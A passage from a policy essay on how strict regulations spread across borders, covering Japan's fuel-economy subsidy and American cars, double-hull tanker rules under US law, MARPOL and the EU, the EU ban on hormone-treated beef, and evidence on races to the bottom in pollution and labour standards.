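Ito and colleagues argue that the American versions improved because redesigning a model for Japan makes it cheaper to improve the same model for the United States. If so, the American improvement should be larger when a maker builds a model in one location and ships it to several markets than when it builds separate versions in each. The estimated improvement was about seven percentage points larger for a model with all its production in one location than for a model with only half its production in its main location, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

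Firmer evidence comes from models whose Japanese and American versions already differed before the subsidy. For every 10% gap in fuel economy between the two versions in 2009, the American version later improved by about two percentage points less. A firm that already maintains two versions saves little by keeping them alike.

Cheaper technology in general is a less likely explanation. If the subsidy had only helped Toyota build better engines at lower cost, Toyota could have used those engines in its American-only models too, and no gap would have opened between the two groups. To the extent that Toyota did so, the 8.65% understates the full effect.

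Ito and colleagues also built an economic model of the two car markets, in which carmakers choose prices and fuel economy to maximise their combined profit. Let *J* be the fuel economy of a car's Japanese version and *U* that of its American version. The cost of redesigning the car includes the term *g* × *J* × *U*, so the cost of raising *U* by one unit includes *g* × *J*. If *g* is negative, raising the Japanese version's fuel economy makes it cheaper to improve the American version's. The researchers estimated *g* from prices, sales and car features. The estimate was negative in every version of the analysis, and more strongly negative for car models with concentrated production.

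Sharing the design work does not remove the extra cost of building each car. In the model, one more mile per gallon adds roughly $700 to the cost of producing a car for the American market. Makers had to recover that cost from American buyers, who received no subsidy. This helps explain why makers passed on only part of the improvement.

### The spillover multiplier

Although the American cars improved by only a third as much, they accounted for most of the carbon savings. Ito and colleagues measure this with a "spillover multiplier", the total reduction in CO2 emissions in both countries divided by the reduction in Japan alone. Their first estimate is 5.42, so the American reduction was 4.42 times the Japanese one. The table shows where the figure comes from, with ratios calculated before rounding.

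| | Japan | United States | US figure relative to Japan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per car each year | 3,206 | 11,218 | 3.5 times |
| CO2 saved per affected car each year | 0.16 tons | 0.28 tons | 1.7 times |
| Number of affected cars | 2.1 million | 5.4 million | 2.6 times |
| Total CO2 saved each year | 338,000 tons | 1,494,000 tons | 4.42 times |

The improvement saved about half as much fuel per mile in a car in the United States as in one in Japan. But Americans drove 3.5 times as far, so each affected car there saved 1.7 times as much CO2 over a year, and the United States had 2.6 times as many affected cars. The multiplier depends heavily on the figures for driving distance. If cars in Japan travelled twice as far as the table shows, the multiplier would be 3.21.

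This first estimate counts only the models on sale in both countries. Other makers may also have changed their cars to compete with the improved ones, so Ito and colleagues used their economic model to simulate both markets with and without the subsidy, letting every maker adjust its prices and fuel economy. The multiplier fell to 4.04, with yearly savings of 0.75 million tonnes in Japan and 2.27 million in the United States.

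The multiplier fell because the estimated saving in Japan more than doubled, while the American one rose by about half. The Japanese estimate probably grew more because the simulation covers the whole Japanese market, including subsidised cars that makers never sold in America. Competitors' reactions do not explain the fall. In the simulation, the subsidy led other cars on the American market to use 2.2% less fuel per mile and unsubsidised cars in Japan to use 3.4% more, and both changes increase the American share of the savings.

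In both estimates, most of the benefit falls outside Japan. The Japanese case is good evidence that smaller emitters' actions can matter for the climate, though Ito told the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (2026) that many people think only the largest emitters' actions do. But the multiplier depends on the size of the receiving market as well as the strength of the spillover. If the makers had passed on the same third of the improvement to a country with few cars and short journeys, the multiplier would have been barely above one.

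### Other countries and binding rules

Ito and colleagues repeated the comparison for Germany and India. In Germany, models also sold in Japan improved by about 8% relative to the others, a statistically significant effect close to the American one. The Indian evidence is much weaker because it rests on only 147 observations, and the effect is significant only when the analysis compares each model with itself over time. Those estimates also put the improvement above 30%, more than in Japan itself, so they are hard to interpret as Japanese improvements carried over to India.

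Carmakers could ignore the subsidy and still sell in Japan, which a binding rule on every car would not have allowed. Such a rule might have forced larger changes to the Japanese versions, but the study doesn't show whether makers would then have passed on a larger or smaller share of those changes to the cars they sold in the United States. Ito and colleagues also did not examine whether makers with improved cars lobbied for stricter rules abroad, and their results do not depend on any foreign government changing its law.

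The American versions did not have to reach the Japanese target either. They became more efficient on average, which is only a partial de facto effect. Carmakers could also keep selling inefficient models made only for the American market, so average efficiency could rise without any improvement in the least efficient cars.

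## Double-hull oil tankers and the tightening of a treaty

The Japanese subsidy improved some American cars without any change in American law, but in the case of oil tankers the law itself changed. After the United States began to shut out single-hull tankers, governments wrote a similar rule into a treaty covering most of the world's tanker fleet. They later tightened that rule twice under pressure from Europe.

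### Hulls, flags and ports

In a single-hulled tanker, one layer of steel separates the oil from the sea. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer inside the first, up to two metres away, so an accident can tear the outer plating without reaching the cargo. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) made the theoretical estimate that replacing single hulls with double ones would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and cut the volume of oil lost in such accidents by two-thirds. Spills in American waters fell in the early 1990s, but the double-hull rule can't explain that drop, because the first compulsory retirements of single-hulled tankers came only in 1995.

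Two kinds of government have authority over a tanker. The flag state, where the owner registers the ship, must make it meet agreed international standards. The law of the sea lets the port state, where the ship calls, set its own conditions of entry if it publishes them and notifies the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. A country can do much less about a foreign tanker that only sails past its coast.

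The main international standards on pollution from ships are in MARPOL, a convention that governments negotiated through the IMO in 1973 and expanded in 1978. Governments can amend it fairly easily, because a change takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from countries with half of the world's tanker fleet. Vogel thought trading up needed strong international institutions of this kind.

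### The American law and the treaty's answer

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. After trying for 15 years to pass a law on oil spills, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act required new tankers to have a double hull to operate in American waters, whatever flag they flew. Existing single-hulled tankers could keep operating there until they reached an age limit, which depended on their size and fell over time. For the largest tankers, the limit was 28 years in 1995 and 23 years from 2000.

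Three months after the act passed, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement at the IMO. Congress had already set the American rule, so other governments could only decide whether to match it. In March 1992 they adopted a requirement close to the American one.

| | Oil Pollution Act (1990) | MARPOL rules (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| New tankers covered | Ordered after June 1990 or delivered from 1994 | Ordered from July 1993 or delivered from July 1996 |
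| Larger new tankers (over 5,000 tons) | Double hull | Double hull, "mid-deck" design or another approved equivalent |
| Smaller new tankers | Double hull or an approved equivalent | Double bottom or double sides; no rule below 600 tons |
| Existing single-hulled tankers | Age limits by size from 1995, with final dates of 2010 and 2015 | Age limit of 30 years, with extra protection from 25; smaller tankers exempt |

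A mid-deck tanker has double sides but no double bottom. A horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks, and if a rock pierces the bottom, water pressure pushes the oil into other tanks instead of letting it pour out. An IMO study concluded that the design was as good as a double hull when judged by total oil lost. American officials disagreed. Two of them explained in Marine Link's *Double Hull Update* that nobody had yet built such a ship and that the United States wanted proof before the IMO accepted the design.

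The United States was the only country to reserve its position on the 1992 rules, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992). It did so again when governments revised the rules in 2001, and kept its own act as the standard for ships entering its waters. The American timetable generally applied to large, fairly new tankers sooner than MARPOL's did, but MARPOL's applied sooner to small, old ones, including about 40 American ships. An owner who wanted to trade everywhere had to meet the stricter rule on each point, which is the kind of combined standard that Bradford predicts.

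The dispute over the mid-deck helps to separate the effect of the American market from that of the treaty. MARPOL allowed owners to build mid-deck tankers, but those ships could not have entered American ports. According to *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Research Council's report, the double hull had become the industry standard by 1998. Owners may also have distrusted an untried design. But they chose the design that the United States required when the treaty allowed either, which looks like a de facto effect of American law.

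### A ship has only one hull

For an individual ship, the double-hull rule was almost completely indivisible, because a tanker takes the same hull to every port it visits, whereas a carmaker can sell different models in Japan and America. The European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) called it "practically impossible" to convert a single-hulled tanker, and since the age limits fell near the end of a ship's commercial life, most owners would scrap the ship instead.

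A fleet is easier to divide, since an owner with ten tankers could send the double-hulled ones to Texas and the rest to Asia, and the American law didn't prevent this. But short-term charters grew from about 10% of the business in 1974 to 50% in 1999, which made it riskier to own a ship that some ports would refuse. An owner who doesn't know where the next cargo is going has good reason to order a ship that can go anywhere, especially when the United States takes a quarter of the world's crude oil imports.

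Double hulls were expensive for the industry but added little to the price of oil products. The National Research Council estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled trading fleet with double-hulled ships, and running them for 20 years, would cost about $30 billion more than an equivalent single-hulled fleet. The Commission, citing the same research, put the added cost of oil products at roughly 10 cents a barrel, less than 1% of their price.

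Shipowners and flag states also had reasons to prefer a single worldwide rule once the United States had acted. *Preventing Oil Pollution from Shipping*, a legal study of European tanker policy, explains that conflicting national rules on construction leave owners unsure which standards apply and make voyages more expensive. Flag states hesitate to burden their own ships unless others do the same, and a common rule removes that worry. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, said it was "very satisfied" with the 1992 agreement, mainly because the agreement left room for new designs. In 2000 and 2001 the association backed a faster timetable that brought Europe's plans into line with the American law.

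The double-hulled share of the tanker fleet rose gradually, from 6% in 1991 to 22% in 1997 and 51% at the end of 2002, according to Intertanko figures reproduced in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). Most of that rise came after MARPOL required double hulls or an equivalent on new ships, so it can't show how far American law alone would have changed the fleet.

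### Europe brings the dates forward

At first, the American law could have made tanker traffic more dangerous for other countries. From 2005 the United States would turn away many ageing single-hulled tankers that MARPOL still allowed to sail. *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)142-4* (2000) describes a study for the Commission, which estimated that between 2000 and 2025 an average of 15% of crude oil tankers would be barred from the United States but still allowed under MARPOL. The Commission feared that these ships would come to Europe. The National Research Council worried instead that the worst of the old, very large tankers might head for the United States, because Japan and South Korea were discouraging old ships and an exemption in the American law let single-hulled tankers unload at certain offshore sites until 2015.

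Europe had to match the American dates or risk receiving the ships that America refused. This reason for copying a strict rule differs from the one in Vogel's sequence because it did not require European exporters to lobby for an American standard that they already met.

The Commission made this argument in March 2000, three months after the *Erika*, a 25-year-old single-hulled tanker, broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. It proposed closing European ports to single-hulled tankers on dates close to the American ones. Agence Europe's *Council welcomes, in principal, Commission Communication against "oil slicks"* (2000) reports that most member states agreed with the aim but wanted to pursue it internationally. By the end of the year, their ministers were threatening a separate European ban if there was no global action, according to a Reuters report in Marine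 Link, *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001).

In April 2001 the IMO's members agreed to a faster timetable. European ministers claimed victory, and the EU put the same dates into its own law. The dates were later than those the Commission had first proposed, but it accepted them because they would speed up the phase-out worldwide, not only in European waters.

In November 2002, the *Prestige* sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. It was 26 years old, and the new timetable would have let it sail until March 2005. The Commission went back to its original dates for large tankers, and this time the EU acted before the IMO. From 21 October 2003, it barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and brought forward the phase-out dates for the rest. That December, a special session of the IMO's environment committee made similar changes to the treaty,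 which took effect in April 2005.

The table compares the final dates for existing single-hulled tankers. "Older large" tankers mostly date from before 1982. "Newer large" tankers have separate ballast water tanks that shield part of the cargo.

| Rule | Older large tankers | Newer large tankers | Smaller tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990 | 2010 | 2010 or 2015 | 2010 or 2015 |
| MARPOL, 1992 | 2007 to 2012 | 2026 | None |
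| European Commission's proposal, 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
| MARPOL, 2001, and EU law, 2002 | 2007 | 2015 | 2015 |
| EU law, 2003 | 2005 | 2010 | 2010 |
| MARPOL, December 2003 | 2005 | 2010 | 2010 |

Many ships had to stop earlier because they reached an age limit. The later American date applied to ships with a double bottom or double sides and to the smallest tankers. The last two rules also made exceptions for partly protected ships, and MARPOL let flag states extend the lives of some others, but not beyond 2015 or the age of 25. The treaty was now stricter on one point than the American law that had started the process. After 2010, a tanker with only a double bottom or double sides could trade internationally until it was 25 at most, while the American limit for larger ships of this kind was 28 or 30.

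### Spills and threats

Every round of tightening followed a disaster, so the spills alone could explain the whole sequence, without market access. They do explain the timing, since neither the American law nor the European ones would have passed when they did without them. Spills can also lead governments to negotiate without a port ban. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster of 1967, governments drew up the IMO conventions that included MARPOL.

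But other spills led to much less. After the *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments mostly issued declarations urging one another to ratify existing treaties. Two more wrecks, off Spain in 1992 and Shetland in 1993, led to a common European policy on safe seas but not to earlier dates for phasing out single-hull tankers. One reason is that European decisions on maritime safety required unanimity until the 1990s. A spill creates public demand for action, but the response depends partly on whether some governments can act without the consent of the rest.

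Participants disagreed about how much the threat of acting alone had mattered. The Commission wrote in 2000 that the American law had "forced" the IMO to follow suit in 1992. The Commission was arguing for European action, so its account is not neutral, but the order of events supports it. The American proposal led to the 1992 rules, which differed from it mainly in details that other governments or shipowners disliked.

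William O'Neil, the IMO's secretary-general, took the opposite view of 2003. In Marine Link's *EU Regulation on Single-Hull Oil Tankers Sparks Concern* (2003), he argued that a global industry needs global standards. He complained that the EU had bypassed the IMO even though the IMO had responded well to the *Erika* and had already agreed to consider Europe's new proposals quickly. O'Neil had his own institution to defend, and the IMO's response to the *Erika* had come after European ministers threatened to act alone. Still, the December meeting was already scheduled when the European law took effect, so the law did not cause the IMO to hold it.

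In 2001, when the EU had only threatened to act, the IMO's members agreed to dates up to five years later than the Commission wanted. In 2003, with an EU law in force, they matched its main dates within two months. The second wreck had also made delay harder to defend, so the difference can't be credited to the law alone. Governments would probably have tightened MARPOL eventually without American or European threats, but it is hard to believe that they would have required double hulls as early as 1992 or ended most single-hulled trade by 2010. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds likewise attributes the phase-out largely to prompting by the United States and Europe. *The European Union's role in the prevention of vessel-source pollution* (Liu and Maes, 2010) reports that observers largely regard the EU's approach as a success but have criticised its tendency to act unilaterally.

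Acting alone also created problems for others. In December 2003 a 24-year-old Russian tanker was carrying 55,000 tonnes of heavy oil from Latvia to Singapore. Spain threatened to ban it if it passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, so it went round the Cape of Good Hope instead. The detour added 14 days to the voyage and moved the risk of a spill to other coasts.

### Tankers that never called at strict ports

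Many tankers never needed access to American or European ports. Even some that European companies owned carried oil from the Middle East to Japan throughout their service and seldom or never entered a European port. The American law did not oblige the owners of these ships to retire them, but MARPOL did, because it binds a ship through its flag, wherever it sails. The treaty therefore turned a condition for entering certain ports into something close to a global minimum standard.

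The treaty's minimum standard had gaps in coverage and enforcement. When governments adopted the 1992 rules, owners in countries outside MARPOL controlled a tenth of the world's tanker fleet. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that the 2003 ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hulled tankers lets a government exempt ships that stay within one country's waters. The IMO also has no power to make a negligent flag state enforce the rules. Port inspectors partly make up for this by checking visiting ships, but these checks give the least protection to countries whose own inspections are weak. The treaty also lets ports refuse a single-hulled tanker even if its flag state has extended its service life, and EU members declared in advance that they would.

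## The European ban on hormone-treated beef

The European Union banned meat from hormone-treated cattle and has applied the ban to imports since 1989. Farmers can divide a herd by market, so American beef producers raised some cattle without hormones for Europe and the rest for everyone else. The United States has never adopted the ban and still disputes the reasons for it.

### Six hormones

American farmers have used growth-promoting hormones since the 1950s. The hormones make cattle grow larger and faster on less feed, which lowers costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), about two-thirds of American cattle receive them, including about 90% of those on feedlots, where farmers fatten cattle before slaughter.

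The European ban covers six of these substances. Oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in animals, while zeranol, trenbolone acetate and melengestrol acetate are synthetic. In 1981 the European Community began restricting the natural hormones to medical treatment and prohibiting the synthetic ones. American objections delayed the full ban on imports until 1 January 1989.

Public alarm in Europe began in the 1970s, when reports that French veal producers were illegally using another hormone, DES, coincided with reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. Farmers also had a commercial reason to support the ban, because the Community was paying to store large surpluses of beef and they feared cheaper imports. Consumer groups and cattle farmers therefore wanted the same rule, the kind of alliance Vogel called "Baptists and bootleggers".

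The ban is partly a process standard, because it governs how farmers raise cattle, but its stated purpose is to keep residues out of the meat. The EU can also enforce it at the border.

### A separate supply chain

In 1989 the two governments agreed on controls that would let some American beef into Europe. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) certifies this beef through its Non-Hormone Treated Cattle programme.

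1. Auditors approve each farm and feedlot and return every year.
2. The producer identifies each animal individually and signs a statement that it has never received growth hormones.
3. The slaughterhouse keeps these animals and their meat apart from all others.
4. Independent laboratories test tissue samples for residues.
5. USDA inspectors issue certificates for each shipment.

Producers outside the programme can still use hormones. By December 2016 the USDA list of approved suppliers had little more than a dozen entries, though some were groups that may cover several farms. The separation from hormone-treated beef was not always reliable, and disputes over banned hormones in supposedly hormone-free shipments slowed negotiations at one point. Australia, where hormones are also legal, runs its own accreditation scheme for cattle bound for Europe, according to MLA's *Market Snapshot* (2026),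 a guide from the Australian livestock industry's marketing body.

Some slaughterhouse practices are harder to separate. American plants wash carcasses with antimicrobial treatments, most of which the EU forbids. The industry said its exporters did not use these washes on beef for Europe, but that setting aside part of a plant's production was often difficult. In 2013 the EU relaxed its rule slightly by allowing lactic acid on beef carcasses.

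### One kilogram in a thousand

The United States exported 11,340 tonnes of beef to the EU in 2025, according to the Irish Farmers Journal (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports the USDA's export forecast for 2026 and the expected change from 2025, which together imply total American beef exports of about 1.17 million tonnes in 2025. A later S&P Global report on USDA forecasts implies production of about 11.8 million tonnes. The EU therefore took about 1% of American beef exports and 0.1% of production. These shares are rough, since trade and production statistics may weigh meat differently.

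Complying with the ban would not have opened the whole European market. European farmers supply 96% of the beef that Europeans eat, and imports outside the quotas face a tariff of 12.8% plus about €3 per kilogram. Bradford points out that a market's influence on an industry depends on how much the industry sells there, and this applies especially to beef.

A rough calculation shows why American producers did not change the whole herd. The United States now has a European duty-free quota of 35,000 tonnes a year. If American exporters filled it, their sales would come to about $420 million, according to Flammini's *U.S. announces expanded beef trade with Europe*. Spread over all American beef production, that is about 3.6 cents a kilogram. If giving up hormones added more than this to the cost of beef, converting the whole industry would cost more than the industry would earn from a full quota.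 The amount sold outside the strict market, *L* in the earlier formula, is about a thousand times what Europe buys, so even a very small compliance cost per kilogram favours producing two versions.

American beef exporters have much more to lose in other markets than in Europe. In 2025 China let the registrations of most American beef plants expire, and exports to China fell by 69% to $498 million, according to EuroMeatNews. The drop of about $1.1 billion was more than twice the value of a full European quota.

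### Justifying the ban under trade law

When Europe extended the ban to imports in 1989, the United States responded with 100% tariffs on European goods worth about $93 million a year. The US gained a stronger legal argument in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement on food safety and animal and plant health came into force. The agreement lets each government choose its own level of health protection, but a government that goes beyond international standards must have a scientific justification.

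The United States brought a WTO case against the ban in 1996, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined the complaint. In August 1997 a WTO panel ruled against the EU on three grounds: the ban was not based on international standards, it was not based on a risk assessment, and it made unjustified distinctions that restricted trade. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding about the missing risk assessment, according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service, but its February 1998 ruling left the EU free to carry one out. An arbitrator gave the EU until 13 May 1999 to comply.

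The EU missed the deadline and kept the ban. The WTO cannot repeal a member's law, but it can authorise the injured country to retaliate up to a set value. The United States asked for $202 million a year, and the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. In July 1999 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and Dijon mustard. It spared Britain, which had supported lifting the ban. American imports of the targeted products fell from about $130 million a year in 1997–98 to under $15 million in 2008. The tariffs hurt European exporters and American shoppers but did not directly help American ranchers.

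Meanwhile the EU tried to supply the missing justification. It commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific advisers concluded that one hormone, oestradiol-17β, could cause cancer and that there was too little data on the other five to calculate a risk. In 2003 the EU banned oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five provisionally, relying on a clause in the SPS Agreement for cases where the evidence is incomplete.

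In March 2008 another panel found this evidence insufficient. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in October, showing the EU more deference, but let the American tariffs continue. By then the case had lasted twelve years. Under trade law, the EU had been forced to fund research, rewrite its ban and accept a penalty, but it still barred hormone-treated beef. A smaller economy might have given way, or never adopted the ban for fear of retaliation.

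### Protecting consumers at home

American regulators maintain that hormone residues in beef have no physiological significance for people. The United States cites reviews by international and British expert committees, and a 1995 conference organised by the European Commission, which found no evidence of a health risk from the natural hormones. The 1997 panel concluded that none of the EU's evidence on these growth promoters showed an identifiable risk when farmers followed good practice. The Meat Institute (2025), which represents American packers, calls the European approach "hazard-based", meaning that it responds to the harm a substance could do rather than the likelihood of harm at the doses people consume. The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, accused the EU of "fake science", according to The Washington Times (2025).

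The EU relies on the precautionary principle, under which a government may act before scientists have fully established a risk. In 2007 its food safety authority found convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat have higher rates of certain hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was unknown whether hormone residues contribute.

The United States has the stronger case that no one has demonstrated harm from hormone residues at normal doses. Whether a government may still refuse a risk that scientists have been unable to measure is partly a political choice. Health was also not the only motive for the ban, since Europe had beef surpluses and its farmers feared imports.

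The EU did not need other countries to adopt its rule. The ban applies to European farmers and anyone who exports meat to Europe, but Americans can still eat hormone-treated beef at home. If the aim was to keep Europeans from eating such beef, the separate supply chain served that aim well, even though the rule did not spread.

### Trading tariffs for quotas

In January 2009 the United States announced a wider list of tariffs, including one of 300% on Roquefort. It never applied them, because the two sides reached a settlement in May. The EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States dropped its remaining retaliatory tariffs in 2011.

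| Period | American beef shipped to the EU each year | Main quota for hormone-free beef |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4,900 tonnes | 11,500 tonnes at a 20% tariff |
| 2010 | About 16,500 tonnes | A further 20,000 tonnes, duty-free |
| 2013–2015 | 17,000–18,000 tonnes | Duty-free quota raised to 45,000 tonnes, shared with other countries |
| 2025 | 11,340 tonnes | Duty-free share reserved for the United States, reaching 35,000 tonnes in 2026 |

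Exporters from Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of the shared quota, and in December 2016 the United States took steps to restore its tariffs. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve part of the quota for American beef, starting at 18,500 tonnes. American exports were then about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they have since fallen. The hormone rule only partly explains the decline. Cattle are also scarce in the United States, where strong demand and record beef prices leave producers little reason to raise untreated cattle for Europe.

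The 2025 trade framework between the United States and the EU also left the ban in place, though it improved access for American pork and bison. In May 2026 the US Trade Representative's office welcomed European legislation to cut tariffs under the deal but said that the EU still had to address non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). The EU gave final approval to its modified version of the deal in June, according to Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*. The United States has put similar pressure on European digital rules.

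### Why the ban did not spread

Only some of Vogel's conditions were present. The EU was large and rich, and an alliance of campaigners and producers supported the rule, but no comparable alliance formed among American producers. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, the largest group of American cattle producers, has long opposed the ban. The few ranchers in the certified chain could have lobbied for an American ban to raise their rivals' costs, but such a ban would also have qualified every other rancher to compete for the same limited European quota.

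International institutions, Vogel's third condition, worked against the ban. The IMO had helped to spread double hulls, but the SPS Agreement required the EU to justify its rule, because international food-standards bodies had judged the hormones safe when farmers used them properly.

Most of Bradford's conditions were met. The EU had the will and the capacity to exclude treated beef, and its consumers could not move away. But producers could easily separate beef for Europe from the rest of their output, and they could sell only a tiny part of their output there.

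The EU has influenced American and Canadian rules in other fields. *Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship* (Princen, 2004) compared the beef ban with the EU's data protection directive, which threatened to block transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules. Princen found a California effect in the data case but not in the beef case, and concluded that existing explanations of the effect were incomplete. The strict market and its trading partners were the same in both cases, so the EU's size and wealth cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is that more business was at stake in the data case. The beef ban initially cost American exporters an estimated $100 million a year in a single industry, while companies in many industries moved personal data across the Atlantic. Two cases are too few to show how much this mattered compared with other differences between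 them.

A strict foreign rule can also influence a country's politics without changing what its producers do. *Political Transfer and "Trading Up"?*, a study of the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food, found evidence of policy change in the United States even though American firms had not adopted European standards. The study attributes this to "political transfer", in which concern in one country mobilises people in another. European concern about hormones in beef has had no comparable result in the United States, where farmers still use them widely.

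## Factory pollution and labour rights

The EU could turn away hormone-treated beef, but an importing country can rarely refuse a steel beam or a cotton shirt because the factory that made it polluted a river or suppressed a union. World trade rules let governments keep out goods made by prisoners, but not goods from factories that violate other core labour rights, according to Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*. A standard for how goods are made therefore raises a factory's costs without gaining it access to any market, so if races to the bottom happen, they should be easiest to find in factory pollution and labour rights.

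### Undercutting a neighbour

Suppose two similar countries compete for ten factories. Each factory brings its host country $20 million a year in wages and taxes, but without a pollution filter it also does $8 million a year of damage to people nearby. The owner pays for the filter, so if only one country requires filters, all ten factories go to the other. If both countries have the same rule, each gets five. The table gives each country's yearly gain in millions of dollars.

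| | B requires filters | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires filters | A 100, B 100 | A 0, B 120 |
| A does not | A 120, B 0 | A 60, B 60 |

A and B each gain by dropping their own rule, whatever the other does, so both end up with $60 million instead of $100 million. This can happen even if neither government is corrupt or indifferent to pollution. Neither can fix the problem alone, because the first to restore its rule loses all its factories. A binding agreement between them would be worth $40 million a year to each.

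The result depends on the numbers. If an unfiltered factory did more than $10 million of damage, neither country would gain by being the first to drop the rule. The example also assumes that every factory will move to save the price of a filter.

Governments may relax rules even for factories that don't relocate, because local firms compete with foreign ones for customers and complain about costs their rivals don't bear. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, think this lobbying matters more than relocation, since earlier research had found that firms very rarely leave a country because of its environmental rules.

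### Whether factories move

Surveys in the 1990s found little evidence that strict environmental rules drove industry away. But the early studies measured strictness crudely. A place may also have strict rules because it already has a lot of industry, which would hide any deterrent effect. *Environmental Federalism*, a 2014 survey by Millimet, describes how later researchers dealt with these problems and found larger effects.

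Many studies of how pollution rules affect factories used the American Clean Air Act. Since 1972, counties whose air fails a federal standard have faced stricter regulation than counties whose air meets it. Becker and Henderson estimated that failing the ozone standard cut the number of new plants in four polluting industries by 26–45%. Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to the others. The national loss was probably smaller, because a plant that opens in a county that meets the standard instead of one that fails it widens the gap between them without reducing the national total.

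Studies of trade and investment between countries provide similar evidence. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, they attributed to regulation a change in net imports equal to 10% of the growth in trade. Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, found that countries attracted more foreign investment when they weakened employment protection, and that the more mobile kinds of investment responded most.

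Governments have some reason to fear losing business. They may also compete for investment that would have come anyway. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* that for governments to compete, politicians only need to believe that lax rules attract investment.

### Weaker laws, missing laws and unenforced laws

A government under this pressure can weaken a law, decide against a stricter one, or stop enforcing the law it has. Weakening a law attracts the most attention and usually needs other people's consent. Cao and Prakash (2012), in *Trade Competition and Environmental Regulations*, examine the role of "veto players", people or institutions that can block policy changes. A government that can't get a repeal past them may still be able to reduce enforcement by sending fewer inspectors.

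Regulatory chill, in which a government decides against a stricter law, is the hardest of the three to detect. Suppose a country limits a pollutant from chimneys to 400 units. Its government wants a limit of 100 but settles for 200 because it fears losing a steelworks. Anyone who looks up the law will see that the government halved the limit, but not that it wanted to go further. Standards can therefore rise generally despite a good deal of chill. Researchers can look for it only indirectly, by checking whether governments with lax competitors tighten their rules less than similar governments with strict competitors.

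Laws can also look strong on paper when the government doesn't enforce them, so researchers who only count laws will miss the lack of enforcement. Measuring pollution or violations may reveal it, but it's hard to tell whether the government is responsible.

### Rivals for the same customers

Cao and Prakash (2010), in *Trade Competition and Domestic Pollution*, measured pollution in 140 countries from 1980 to 2003. They treated two countries as rivals if both exported the same products to the same places. By this measure, two countries that both sell shirts to Germany are close rivals even if they never trade with each other.

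The researchers then compared changes in pollution intensity, roughly the amount of pollution per unit of output. They used sulphur dioxide to measure air pollution and biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes consume as they break down waste, to measure water pollution. Countries followed their rivals on water pollution whether the rivals became cleaner or dirtier, but on air pollution only when the rivals became dirtier.

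The air result is consistent with a race to the bottom. The water result suggests that competition makes rivals more alike, and that the direction of change depends on who moves first. Neither result is direct evidence of what governments did. Rivals in this study sell the same things, so a surge in world demand for one product that is dirty to make could raise pollution in all of them even if no government relaxed its rules.

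### Labour laws and export markets

Greenhill and colleagues studied how customers, rather than rivals, influenced labour standards in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. They expected these countries to move towards the standards of the countries that bought their goods, partly because campaigners and consumers in the buying countries put pressure on importing firms.

The researchers used an index of collective labour rights, meaning the rights to form unions, bargain and strike. It draws on reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an international trade union federation, and covers 37 kinds of violation. A legal ban on unions lowers a country's score for laws, while the murder of a union organiser lowers its score for practices. Each score has a maximum of about 28, and higher is better. For every country, they averaged the scores of its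 export markets, giving more weight to the markets that bought more. In 2002 Honduras, which sent half its exports to the United States, scored 17.5 for its laws, and its export markets averaged 22.7.

When the average score of a country's export markets was one point higher, its own laws scored 0.20 points higher a year later and 0.29 points higher after three years. Total trade made no significant difference, as Perkins and Neumayer also found for exhaust limits.

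The effect on practices was much weaker, at 0.13 points after three years and statistically indistinguishable from zero before that. The three-year effect was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for events that affected all countries in a given year, or for cultural ties and membership of international organisations. The effect on laws remained significant in both checks.

Importers might avoid countries with bad labour records, which would create the same pattern without changing any law. To test this, Greenhill and colleagues replaced each country's actual exports with amounts predicted from distance, income, language and similar factors, and the result for laws held. But their evidence comes mostly from comparing countries with each other. When they followed each country over time, the results were significant only if they left out income and population, so some lasting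 difference between the countries may explain part of the link.

The statistics also don't show whether strict export markets raise labour standards or lax ones lower them, and a sizeable minority of these countries sold mainly to markets with weaker standards than their own. Greenhill and colleagues argue, plausibly, that governments rarely rewrite labour laws to match those of a lax export market. But average scores for both laws and practices fell slightly over the period, so any upward effect from export markets only slowed a decline.

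### Competition over enforcement

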